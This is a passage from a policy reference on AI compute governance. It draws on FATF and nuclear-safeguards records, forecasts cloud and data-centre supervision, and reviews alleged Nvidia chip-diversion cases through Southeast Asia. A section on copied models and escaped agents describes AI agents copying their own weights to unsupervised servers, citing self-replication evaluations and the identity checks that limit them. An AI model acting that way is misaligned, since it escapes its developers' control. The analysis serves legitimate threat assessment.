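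In 2026, 58 of the 205 jurisdictions did not answer the survey, and FATF assumes they had made no progress. The next table likewise counts any jurisdiction that did not report a step as not having taken it. The last column leaves out the twenty or so states with an AI industry and assumes they had all taken every step, so it probably slightly understates the progress of the others.

| Step taken by 2026 | Jurisdictions | Share of all 205 | Share without AI-industry states |
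|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a licensing law | 95 | 46% | 41% |
| Passed a Travel Rule law | 91 | 44% | 38% |
| Inspected a firm | 77 | 38% | 31% |
| Licensed a firm | 76 | 37% | 30% |
| Acted on Travel Rule compliance | 36 | 18% | 9% |

Seven years after the detailed rules, about two in five of the relevant states had the laws. Between a tenth and a third had used them, depending on what counts as use. FATF suggests that many Travel Rule laws are recent and that supervisors may still be helping firms to comply, so the figures in the last row could improve. But some answers are unreliable. A few governments reported that they had inspected firms but had never licensed one.

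Assessors grade the parts of Recommendation 15 separately, and the laws are weakest on the part that includes customer checks and the Travel Rule. Of the 149 jurisdictions with a grade, 29% met or mostly met the requirements of that part, compared with 40% for licensing, 42% for supervision and for finding unlicensed operators, and 58% for international cooperation. Governments apparently find it easier to write licensing rules than rules about what businesses must know about their customers.

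Bans on virtual-asset firms have become more common. In 2023, 16 of 151 jurisdictions (11%) had at least a partial ban, and by 2026, 33 of 144 (23%) did. A ban needs no licensing office, but officials still have to find the firms that ignore it, and only six of the 33 jurisdictions had a satisfactory grade on Recommendation 15. A low-compute state could similarly ban the rental of large numbers of AI chips, which would give it a law to report but change very little.

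Offshore firms are a problem even for careful supervisors. Some exchanges advise customers in countries where they have no licence to disguise their location. Others pose as ordinary retail users to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then pass their own customers' transactions through those accounts. A cloud reseller could similarly hide hundreds of customers from the provider behind a single account. About a third of the jurisdictions with licensing rules now require a licence from some firms with no local office, such as those that advertise to residents.

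### Naming the jurisdictions that matter

Since 2024 FATF has published a table of the jurisdictions with "materially important" virtual-asset activity. It includes all FATF members, plus any other jurisdiction that has more than 0.25% of world trading volume or is among the top 30 for users. The 2026 table has 69 entries, which account for about 97% of the market. FATF uses the table to decide where help and pressure would do the most good, not to criticize the jurisdictions listed.

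The jurisdictions in the table have done much more than the rest. Of the 69, 55 (80%) have a Travel Rule law according to the table, compared with 36 of the other 136 (26%). Of the 63 with a grade on Recommendation 15, 34 (54%) got a satisfactory one, compared with 18 of 86 elsewhere (21%). Publicity cannot explain the whole difference, because the table was bound to include the richer countries and those with the most firms to regulate. The only fully compliant jurisdiction, the Bahamas, got its grade two years before the first table. Wealth does not guarantee a good grade either, since Belgium got the lowest grade in 2025.

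An AI body could copy the method by listing every state with more than a set share of the world's H100-equivalents, along with the states whose residents rent the most computing power. It would then know which thirty or forty governments to visit first. FATF can take trading volumes from public data and check them against figures from blockchain analysis companies, but nobody publishes a reliable count of AI chips by country, so the AI list would depend on the chip register that the states themselves are supposed to supply.

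### Proliferation financing

FATF's rules on financing weapons of mass destruction show how states handle an international blacklist. Since 2012, Recommendation 7 has required states to freeze, without delay, the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has listed in connection with such weapons. Assessors grade the results under Immediate Outcome 11. A universal AI rule with a UN list of barred cloud customers would work in much the same way.

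Only 16% of evaluated countries had a satisfactory grade for these results by June 2025, thirteen years after FATF introduced the rule (FATF, 2025). Banks already had software and staff to check customers against lists of suspected terrorists. In 2022, FATF had found that many countries still lacked a legal way to apply a new UN listing without delay.

Albania is a typical case of a government that improves its law before its results. In 2018 it had the lowest grade both for its law on proliferation sanctions and for results. By 2023 the grade for the law had risen one step, to partially compliant. Over the same years its grade for the equivalent law on terrorist financing rose two steps, to fully compliant. Most governments regard terrorism as a threat at home and rarely see a case of proliferation financing, which may explain part of the difference. A low-compute state would see cases of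 illegal AI training just as rarely.

Assessors also consider how well supervisors monitor banks and other firms, so the 16% does not measure the blacklist alone. A cloud provider with a few hundred large customers could compare their names with a UN list in minutes. It would find it harder to identify customers who hide behind a shell company, and the 9% for company ownership suggests that most states could not help it do so.

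### A forecast for cloud checks and data centres

The ranges below are this reference's own estimates. Like the forecast for border controls and criminal law, they cover 173 states and are given with four-in-five confidence. They apply if a treaty or a Council decision imposes the duties, chip exporters keep pressing host states to comply, and no AI body sends assessors to every country. Perhaps 25 of the 173 states host large data centres, which leaves 148 that do not.

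"In law" means a binding rule is in force. "Working" means officials have examined a provider or a site in the past two years and corrected any problems they found. A state with nothing to supervise can pass by answering a foreign regulator's test question about who owns a local company or a suspected server room.

| Duty and group | In law after 5 years | Working after 5 years | In law after 10 years | Working after 10 years |
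|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud checks, host states | 60–80% | 20–40% | 85–95% | 40–65% |
| Cloud checks, others | 10–25% | 0–3% | 25–45% | 2–8% |
| **Cloud checks, all 173** | 17–33% | 3–8% | 34–52% | 7–16% |
| Data-centre supervision, host states | 70–90% | 30–50% | 90–98% | 50–75% |
| Data-centre supervision, others | 10–25% | 0–4% | 25–50% | 3–10% |
| **Data-centre supervision, all 173** | 19–34% | 4–11% | 34–57% | 10–19% |

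The totals are weighted sums. For cloud checks in law after five years, for example, they come from 15 to 20 host states and 15 to 37 others:

(15 to 20) + (15 to 37) = 30 to 57 states, or 17–33%

The estimates for laws follow the record on virtual assets fairly closely. In 2024, five years after FATF issued the detailed rules, 82 jurisdictions had a licensing law and 65 had a Travel Rule law. Excluding the AI-industry states, the shares are about 34% and 24%. The forecast is a little lower because countries were better prepared to implement Recommendation 15. Nearly every country already had financial supervisors and a law against money laundering, and could extend both to a new kind of firm, but few have an office with any knowledge of cloud customers. The gap between host states and the others resembles the one between FATF's 69 named jurisdictions and the rest.

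Data-centre supervision is slightly more likely than customer checks because it also helps governments manage electricity use, as in Singapore and Malaysia. The sites also cannot move abroad to avoid a regulator. Customer checks are more awkward for providers, which may lose customers over them. A data-centre law written for energy reasons counts towards the forecast only if it requires operators to declare their accelerators.

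### Access to finance and access to chips

Foreign banks become wary of jurisdictions that FATF publicly names. By 2022 it had named over 80, and over 60 of those had made the necessary changes and left the process. Poor governments can make these changes, as Burkina Faso and Mozambique did before leaving the list in October 2025 along with Nigeria and South Africa (FATF, 2025). The changes often take years, though. Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023, and in June 2026 FATF judged its plan substantially complete but still had to check on site.

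Chip supply could play the same role only for host states, and the wider import bans that Trager and colleagues propose would be much harder politically. If even the pressure from exporters disappeared and host states behaved like the others, the share of the 173 states with working cloud checks after ten years would fall from 7–16% to 2–8%.

FATF's pressure has improved countries' laws more than their results. Although it can threaten their access to finance, the average for effectiveness was only 21%. Countries also do much of the work shortly before an inspection. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest assessment of money-laundering risks less than a year before the assessors arrived, often too late to act on it. An AI body that evaluated every state could plausibly raise the share of the 148 others with a law on cloud checks from 25–45% to 40–60% after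 ten years, which would bring the total to 47–65%. It would probably raise the share with working checks by much less.

FATF has reached a similar conclusion about its own system. Under the new round, each country gets a short list of priority actions and three years to carry them out. If a country fails to do so, FATF sends a high-level mission and issues a public statement. There are too few results so far to tell whether this improves effectiveness.

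### A smaller industry to supervise

Cloud supervision might go better than FATF's figures suggest, because there are few firms to supervise. A bank supervisor is responsible for hundreds of institutions, and anti-money-laundering rules also cover lawyers, accountants and estate agents. American and Chinese companies run most of the AI sites that other organisations rent, so a host state might cover most of its rented chips by examining three or four providers. FATF's assessors found that large multinational institutions generally understood their risks, while small firms and the non-financial professions struggled. If the same is true of cloud companies, the few providers with the most chips would also be the easiest to supervise.

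A data centre is also much easier to find than some of the businesses FATF wants states to regulate, because it has a building, a landlord and an electricity contract. Certain trading services for virtual assets run as programs on a public network, with no office and often no obvious owner. In 2026, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such service that fell under their rules, and only two had licensed one. Resellers are the exception, because a company that owns no chips can move as easily as a virtual-asset exchange.

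Large foreign providers may keep their compliance staff and customer files in Seattle or Hangzhou, so a supervisor in Malaysia could examine the local subsidiary without seeing either. Some jurisdictions deal with this by requiring offshore virtual-asset firms to keep a senior compliance officer in the country who has unrestricted access to customer data. Host states could make the same requirement a condition of a data-centre or cloud licence, and it would cost little for a company that has already invested billions there.

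The forecast for host states depends heavily on cloud companies being easier to supervise than banks. It gives host states a 40–65% chance of having working cloud checks after ten years, although only 10% of the countries in FATF's 2022 data supervised firms effectively. If cloud companies prove as hard to supervise as banks, 10–20% would be more realistic for host states, and the total for all 173 states would fall to 3–10%.

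## Where would gaps in implementation raise the risk from AI?

The forecasts based on resolution 1540 and the FATF place most of the unimplemented duties in low-compute states. Those states have almost no chips to control, so the number of missing laws is a poor measure of danger. A gap raises risk only if somebody can use it to get computing power or a model that the rules would have kept from them. They might divert chips in transit, rent chips they are barred from buying, train a model where nobody monitors training, or run a copied model on an unsupervised server.

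### Chips diverted through trading hubs

Nearly all the evidence on diversion concerns Nvidia hardware that reached China despite US export controls, because that is mostly what investigators and journalists have looked for. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

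Epoch AI combined two estimates of the number of diverted chips. For the first, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It guessed that known cases make up 10 to 80% of all diverted chips, with 25% as the middle value, and arrived at about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the chips each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but some of the same chips may appear in both, and the guess about undetected cases draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

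Other estimates are similar, though they are not independent of each other. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington research institute CNAS, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its median estimate is that smuggling supplied 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, but the share could have been between 1% and 40%. Epoch AI adapted part of its model from this work. In a scenario for 2026, the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, assumes that China smuggles 276,000 chips, or 4% of planned US production, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

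The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware reaching China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The article converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by counting only the power the chips themselves use. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes the rest of each server and the cooling, it would run about 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s with the performance of about 1.7 million H100s. Most of this range, from 1.1 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, falls within the upper part of Epoch AI's range. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed how it converts gigawatts to chips.

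Nvidia calls chip diversion insignificant, at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This figure does not contradict an estimate of 3% that tries to count all diverted chips, because court cases include only the chips that prosecutors have found and might be able to prove were diverted.

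The US government has charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. In one of the few cases with a guilty plea, the founder of the Houston company Hao Global admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, as The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports. In the largest case, which is still unproven, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, in March 2026. According to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*, an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say at least $510 million of shipments were diverted to China within a few weeks of 2025. Other reports often merge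 these two figures.

The difference greatly affects the totals. In its list of cases, Epoch AI counts the full $2.5 billion as 141,000 H100-equivalents, although its model allows for half as much. At the same ratio, $510 million would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

In October 2026, US authorities announced the arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went to China through intermediate destinations, again including Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysian companies had paid the firm more than $176 million in ten months, according to Diario TI. The owner has not stood trial either. In both this case and the Supermicro one, the servers allegedly went first to a place where they were allowed to go. A hub that checked only imports would have found nothing wrong, so the gap that matters in such a hub is a missing or unused permit for exports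 and transit.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

In November 2026 the same question arose about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Bloomberg had reported a year earlier that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents because it assumes most were newer chips, but its model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. *The New York Times* later found trade records of at least $4.8 billion in purchases by the Malaysian company up to February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*.

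Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) repeats an accusation from Politico that Megaspeed used subsidiaries to funnel hundreds of thousands of processors into China. That is more than the total Bloomberg had found Megaspeed importing by November 2025, so for the accusation to be true, the company must have bought more later or had another source.

The US Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation in November. On the 23rd, Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American goods and will probably not get one, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does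 not state that any took place.

Megaspeed denies breaking the law. Hindustan Times reported the company's statement in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations". In November 2026, Reuters reported that Megaspeed said it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously. ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* reports that an internal inquiry at Nvidia also found no diversion. Nvidia earned billions from these sales, so its inquiry carries less weight than an independent count. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, yet *The New York Times* reported that the Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

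Press reports often conflate two allegations. One is that chips left Malaysia for China. The other, recounted in Tan (2026), *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, is that they stayed at a data centre in Johor, where Alibaba used them. US rules generally permitted the second at the time. Exporting the chips to China would have broken Malaysian law from July 2025, because the trade ministry never gave Speedmatrix an export permit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

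Speedmatrix needed no permit to import the chips, so Malaysia has no register to check for the other 50,000. They could be in storage, at sites Nvidia did not inspect, with a Malaysian buyer or in China. If Malaysia had recorded serial numbers on arrival and required owners to report each sale, inspectors could have largely established where the chips are in a few weeks. This one company's unexplained chips probably outnumber those of a hundred low-compute states combined.

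### Computing power rented in host states

Chinese companies may already get about as much computing power from renting as from smuggling. The Institute for Progress estimates that China rents 23% of its computing power overseas in 2026 and could rent 32% in 2027, with about two-thirds of the demand in Southeast Asia, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at home at the end of 2025. If those are the other 77%, China rents the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s overseas, including about 400,000 in Southeast Asia. This calculation combines two sources and two years, so it gives only the order of magnitude.

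The same article reports an estimate by the investment bank Natixis that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand and about 15% in Singapore. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the regional share would be 63%. The wide range between the two regional estimates shows how little people outside the industry know about these data centres. Both estimates cover all data centres, not only those with AI chips. Companies use 84% of the region's capacity through colocation, the arrangement in which the landlord knows least about what the machines do.

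Rented clusters can be much larger than the batches in which smuggled chips are usually sold. One grey-market seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle to lease 100,000 processors in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. That many chips could train a frontier model if they were in one place or at well-connected sites.

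A provider can cut off a rented cluster, as Egan and Heim argued, but nobody can take back chips that are already in China. A chip rented in a well-supervised host state is therefore easier to control than a smuggled one, and a rule that drove customers from renting to smuggling would weaken control. In an unsupervised host state, renting loses this advantage in practice, because nobody with the power to stop the work knows what it is.

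### Training out of sight

A third worry is that someone trains a dangerous model in a state where no official would notice. How much hardware this takes depends on the chips' real speed. The next figures assume that an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak. That is common for large runs and about two and a half times slower than the assumption behind the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips. The training time is then:

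time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

The table uses training runs of 10^24 FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban starts, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run in 2025. The power figures are for an efficient site that uses 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | 22 kW |
| 750 | 39 days | 53 years | 1.1 MW |
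| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 14 MW |
| 40,000 | 17 hours | 1 year | 56 MW |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days | 140 MW |

Few low-compute states could power a run of the larger size. Tonga uses a little under 10 megawatts on average, Samoa about 20 and Fiji about 120. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would need around six times Tonga's supply, nearly three times Samoa's or almost half of Fiji's. With newer B200s, the power needed would fall to about 36 megawatts, which is still more than Samoa uses. The H100s would also cost about $1.2 billion at 2025 prices.

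A large training run would be easiest to hide in a host state, among similar buildings. Singapore has about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, and 56 megawatts is 3.5% of that. In Tonga, even the 750-chip cluster would use more than a tenth of the country's electricity, so the power company would know about it before customs did.

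Better training methods will weaken this protection. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (range: five to fourteen). This is close to the fall of two-thirds a year that Scher and colleagues cite. At two-thirds a year, training that takes 40,000 chips for a year today would take 13,000 after one year, 4,400 after two and about 490 after four. It would fit within 750 chips after about three and a half years, or between two and a half and seven years if the halving time is anywhere from five to fourteen months.

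Small clusters may gain less than that from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that progress for small models had been far slower than others assumed. If so, the estimate of three and a half years is too short for someone with 750 chips.

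To raise the risk, a hidden training run must also produce a model that its owner could not download. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which 750 H100s could perform in under four months, but its weights are public. Secret training at this scale adds little danger as long as companies keep publishing strong models. It would add more under a treaty that stopped publication, because a violator would then have a model that nobody else could get.

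For now, frontier training is unlikely to happen in a state with little compute and no inspectors. That could change by about 2030 if the faster estimates are right and if a model as capable as those of 2025 is dangerous enough to matter by then.

### Copied models and escaped agents

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up one terabyte, and 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, have 1.28 terabytes of memory. Two servers in a university basement could run a stolen model of that size, and a smaller model can run on one chip. A state could not reliably find such machines through customs thresholds or licensing laws.

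An AI agent could in principle copy its own weights to a server like this and keep running there without its developer's involvement. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (Pan et al., 2024) reports that, of two open models set up as agents, one produced a running copy of itself in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The trials took place on test machines where nobody was trying to stop the models, and the models already had access to their own weights.

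*RepliBench* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) divides the problem into 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover getting money and servers, copying weights out, and staying in operation. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested had better than even odds of success in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of the 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers and copy weights past simple defences, but they struggled to pass providers' identity checks and to keep a copy running for long. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat.

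Models have improved greatly since those failures in April 2025, so the failures offer little reassurance now. The Medicare breach of 2026 is evidence that an agent can get into a server unnoticed, but not that it can copy itself there, because the agent left only a small test file.

Identity checks matter to the minimum package because, if renting a server is easier for an agent than breaking into one, a provider that verifies its customers removes the easier option. But an agent can look for a careless provider in any country, including the United States, where most of the chips are, so weak supervision in Malawi adds little to its options. Weak supervision in a host state adds more, since a cluster of 10,000 H100s could run 625 copies of the trillion-weight model at once, each serving many tasks, while the university basement could run one.

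### Which gaps matter most

US export rules and the draft treaty address different risks. The export rules aim to keep advanced computing power from China and other embargoed countries. For someone worried about catastrophe, it matters whether anyone builds or releases a model that could escape control or help kill large numbers of people. The ranking below is a judgement from the evidence so far, with 1 as the most serious gap.

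| Gap | Where it matters | Rank for Chinese access | Rank for catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leave without a permit or a record | Trading hubs | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody checks who rents large clusters | Host states | 2 | 1 |
| Company registers omit the real owners | Any state | 3 | 4 |
| Nobody can stop a deployment or pass on a warning | Host states first, then any state | 4 | 3 |
| Clusters below 750 chips go unregistered | Any state | 5 | 5, but rising |

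Washington's main concern is diversion, because at least as many chips are diverted as rented and the diverted chips stay in China for years. For the risk of catastrophe, renting ranks first and diversion second, because renting gives a customer of any nationality tens of thousands of connected chips without official monitoring. Under a treaty that relied on a register, 660,000 missing H100-equivalents would still be a serious gap. Together they could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 22 days, although in practice they belong to many owners.

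Countries also rank differently under the two definitions. The United Arab Emirates is a small problem for Washington because approved companies there can get American chips without a licence, but its large clusters put it near the top of the list for catastrophe risk unless somebody supervises them well. An American company that trained a reckless model in Malaysia would not breach the US rule, which requires only monthly reports on such chips. A Chinese company that rented 2,000 H100s to design car parts would breach it, but would not noticeably raise the risk of catastrophe.

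Washington's list is also hard to check. BIS's new licensing rule names Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries, but according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), it gives no country-specific evidence.

By either definition, eight states account for most of the danger outside the states with an AI industry: Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Brazil. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the 400,000 that Chinese customers rent in Southeast Asia are between a third and two-thirds of the AI capacity there, the region has 3 to 6% of the world's chips. Adding a guess of 1 to 3% for the other four states gives 4 to 9% for all eight. The lower half of that range is more likely, because Pilz and colleagues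 found only about 10% outside the United States and China, and much of that is in Europe and Japan. If the remaining 165 or so states have less than 1% between them, the eight hold at least four-fifths of the chips in states with no AI industry.

Nobody can calculate the same share for trade, because the tariff codes mix AI chips with ordinary electronics. The alleged cases of diversion are a rough substitute. Of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table, the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000, or 89%, and both involve companies in Southeast Asia. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers is counted, the two cases still account for 82%. These percentages are uncertain because they depend on two large cases and because investigators find more diversion in the places they search most.

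### Does the trade move when one state tightens?

A short list of states would soon be useless if diverters and customers moved to the states it left out, as they have moved before. A CNAS analysis of late 2023 found little smuggling. After the United States tightened its controls that October, and again in April 2025, the estimated volume of smuggled chips rose to 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the stricter rules, but chips also became more plentiful in those years.

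Some of the movement was from one way of getting computing power to another. Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, and Tom's Hardware reports that this encouraged Chinese groups to lease computing power instead of smuggling chips. They also bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for the chips they could not get. For a government worried about Chinese access, this is a partial success, because those cards are less useful for advanced work.

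Customers have also looked to new countries. After the White House said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Thailand, Moonshot discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips in Europe. Natixis mentions Chinese deals under review in Japan and ByteDance's data centres in Finland. On smuggling, the American nonprofit C4ADS traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, according to Diario TI. The US government provides most of C4ADS's funding, and the count includes only chips named in the records, according to Tom's Hardware. A separate alleged smuggling group is accused of sending 74 servers to China from Taiwan, where the chips are made.

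All these places already had electronics traders, large data centres or both, and none of the cases ran mainly through a low-compute state. Not all of the trade left Malaysia after the permit rule of July 2025, since customs was still seizing AI servers there in October 2026.

The evidence from the first weeks after the US rule of November 2026 is less clear. Data centres in Asia began offering spare capacity to American buyers, and the price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The drop suggests that Chinese customers did not move at once to other countries with spare chips, but the price had already been falling in October, before the rule. Nvidia has also told partners in Southeast Asia that shipments are temporarily suspended,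 according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, so new sites there may open late for reasons other than demand.

Diversion could move to a low-compute state much faster than renting could. A shipment of 750 H100s fills 94 servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms each and 12 tonnes in total. One cargo aircraft can carry them to any country with a suitable runway and a freight company. Moonshot's 8,000 Blackwell chips would need about 16 megawatts, four-fifths of what Samoa uses, and a building with enough cooling. A state could become a trading hub within weeks of a crackdown in a neighbouring country, but becoming a host state would take years, and its power company would know about the plans in advance.

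## Could a smaller set of duties do the same work?

A permanent exemption for low-compute states would be risky, because any of them could become a trading hub within weeks. But a rule could impose few duties on a state with almost no chips and add more when chips arrive. Nuclear inspection has worked roughly this way since the 1970s.

### The small quantities protocol

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons sign safeguards agreements, promising to report their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check the reports. About half of these states have no reactor and hardly any material. In 1974, the IAEA standardised a simpler arrangement for them, called the small quantities protocol. It suspends most of the agreement's detailed provisions while the state's holdings stay under certain limits, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation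 Organizations and Regimes* (2024). These include one kilogram of plutonium and ten tonnes of natural uranium. The state must also have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* explains.

The original protocol suspended too much, because inspectors had to take a state's word that it qualified for the exemption. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), a state that still has this protocol does not have to send an initial report of its nuclear material, and the agency cannot use its right to verify anything there.

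In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors called this a weakness in the system. It kept the protocol but changed the text and the criteria. The revised version restores the initial report and the right to inspect. It also ends the exemption as soon as a state decides to build a nuclear facility, whereas the old text let the state keep it until the facility was nearly ready for fuel. In a 2024 resolution, the IAEA's member states again welcomed the decision to keep the protocol.

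The Board could not impose the new text because each state had to agree to it in an exchange of letters. By June 2025, 86 states had the revised protocol and 13 still had the original. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether states with the original text are keeping their promises. Elbalad News, an Egyptian outlet, reports that the number of such states fell from 15 in 2024 to 11 at the end of 2025, after Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia switched. More than twenty years after the Board's decision, the EU (2026) urged the remaining states to update or give up their protocols.

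Saudi Arabia outgrew the old protocol while an Argentine company was building it a research reactor. The Saudi energy minister announced in September 2023 that the kingdom would give up the protocol. Two months later the head of the IAEA said the reactor was almost complete, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). The protocol did not end until sometime between July 2024 and June 2025. Nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia misused its exemption, but the exemption covered nearly all of the construction period. An AI rule should therefore end an exemption when someone orders the chips or applies for the power connection. Exemptions should also expire every few years unless the state renews them on the current terms.

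### Chemical weapons law without a chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives small states fewer exemptions. Every member must send an initial declaration, even if it has nothing to declare, and name a national authority as a contact for the inspectorate and other members. Each member must also make the convention's prohibitions part of its criminal law, including for its citizens abroad, and restrict trade in the listed chemicals with states outside the convention. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member, which has no right to refuse. No member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

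Further duties depend on how much each plant makes. For phosgene and other chemicals with large civilian uses, a member must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors may routinely visit those that make more than 200. A country without such plants hosts no such visits but still needs the laws.

Many small members were slow to pass them. In 2016, 19 years after the convention took effect, the 1540 Committee had still found no ban on private manufacture of chemical weapons in 32 UN members. The convention requires other laws too, so more states probably lacked at least one. The record for biological weapons was worse, although the treaty on those weapons also requires a ban. Part of the reason may be that the chemical treaty has a permanent organisation that reminds governments and helps them draft laws, while the biological treaty has only a small support unit.

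### A base duty and three triggers

For AI, every state could have the same base duty. Each would name a contact point, agree in advance to let outside inspectors visit any site at short notice, and file a yearly statement that lists its sites with more than 750 H100-equivalents or confirms that it has none. A ministry in Samoa could prepare the statement by asking the power company whether any customer runs a megawatt of computers. The base duty might take a fifth of one official's time, compared with 1.8 posts for Samoa's full package at the 16-chip threshold.

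A state would take on further duties if it crossed any one of three thresholds. The threshold numbers are guesses, and a treaty would have to let a technical body change them.

| Trigger | What would reveal it | Who would measure it | Duty that begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site plans 1 megawatt or more of computing | Application for a power connection; satellite images if the site generates its own power | Power company; international body | License and inspect the site, and supervise its cloud providers |
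| Buyers order 750 H100-equivalents in a year | Sales records by destination | Chip and server makers, checked by the exporting country | Register chips and report later sales |
| 100 H100-equivalents leave or pass through in a year | Cargo records, serial numbers that turn up abroad, chips missing from declared sites | Customs services at both ends of the route, with chip makers | Require permits for exports and transit |

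The power trigger gives the most warning, because a company has to apply for a grid connection long before it installs any chips. But power capacity is only a rough filter, because newer chips do more computation with the same power, so the final test should be the number and type of chips.

The import trigger must be based on chip orders, because yearly trade statistics would come too late. If chipmakers reported orders as they came in and exporters waited 14 days before shipping, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires, the international body could warn the government before the chips arrived.

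Re-exports are the hardest to measure, because smugglers will not report them. Suppose makers' records show that a country received 1,000 H100s in a year, its declared sites hold 300, and the power company finds no large new customer. The missing 700 would use about a megawatt if running, so they are probably switched off or gone. The government could have 60 days to show where they are before the permit duty begins. This check fails for chips that only change aircraft in the country, because the maker's records still list them under Singapore or Taiwan. A state on such a route might meet the trigger only after another country seized a shipment and traced it back.

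### Tracking by chip makers

For all three triggers, companies or foreign authorities do much of the measuring. Chip makers could do more of it by checking where their products are after the sale. Belfield argues that frontier governance can focus on five to ten of the world's largest companies, and duties are far easier to place on them than on 193 customs services.

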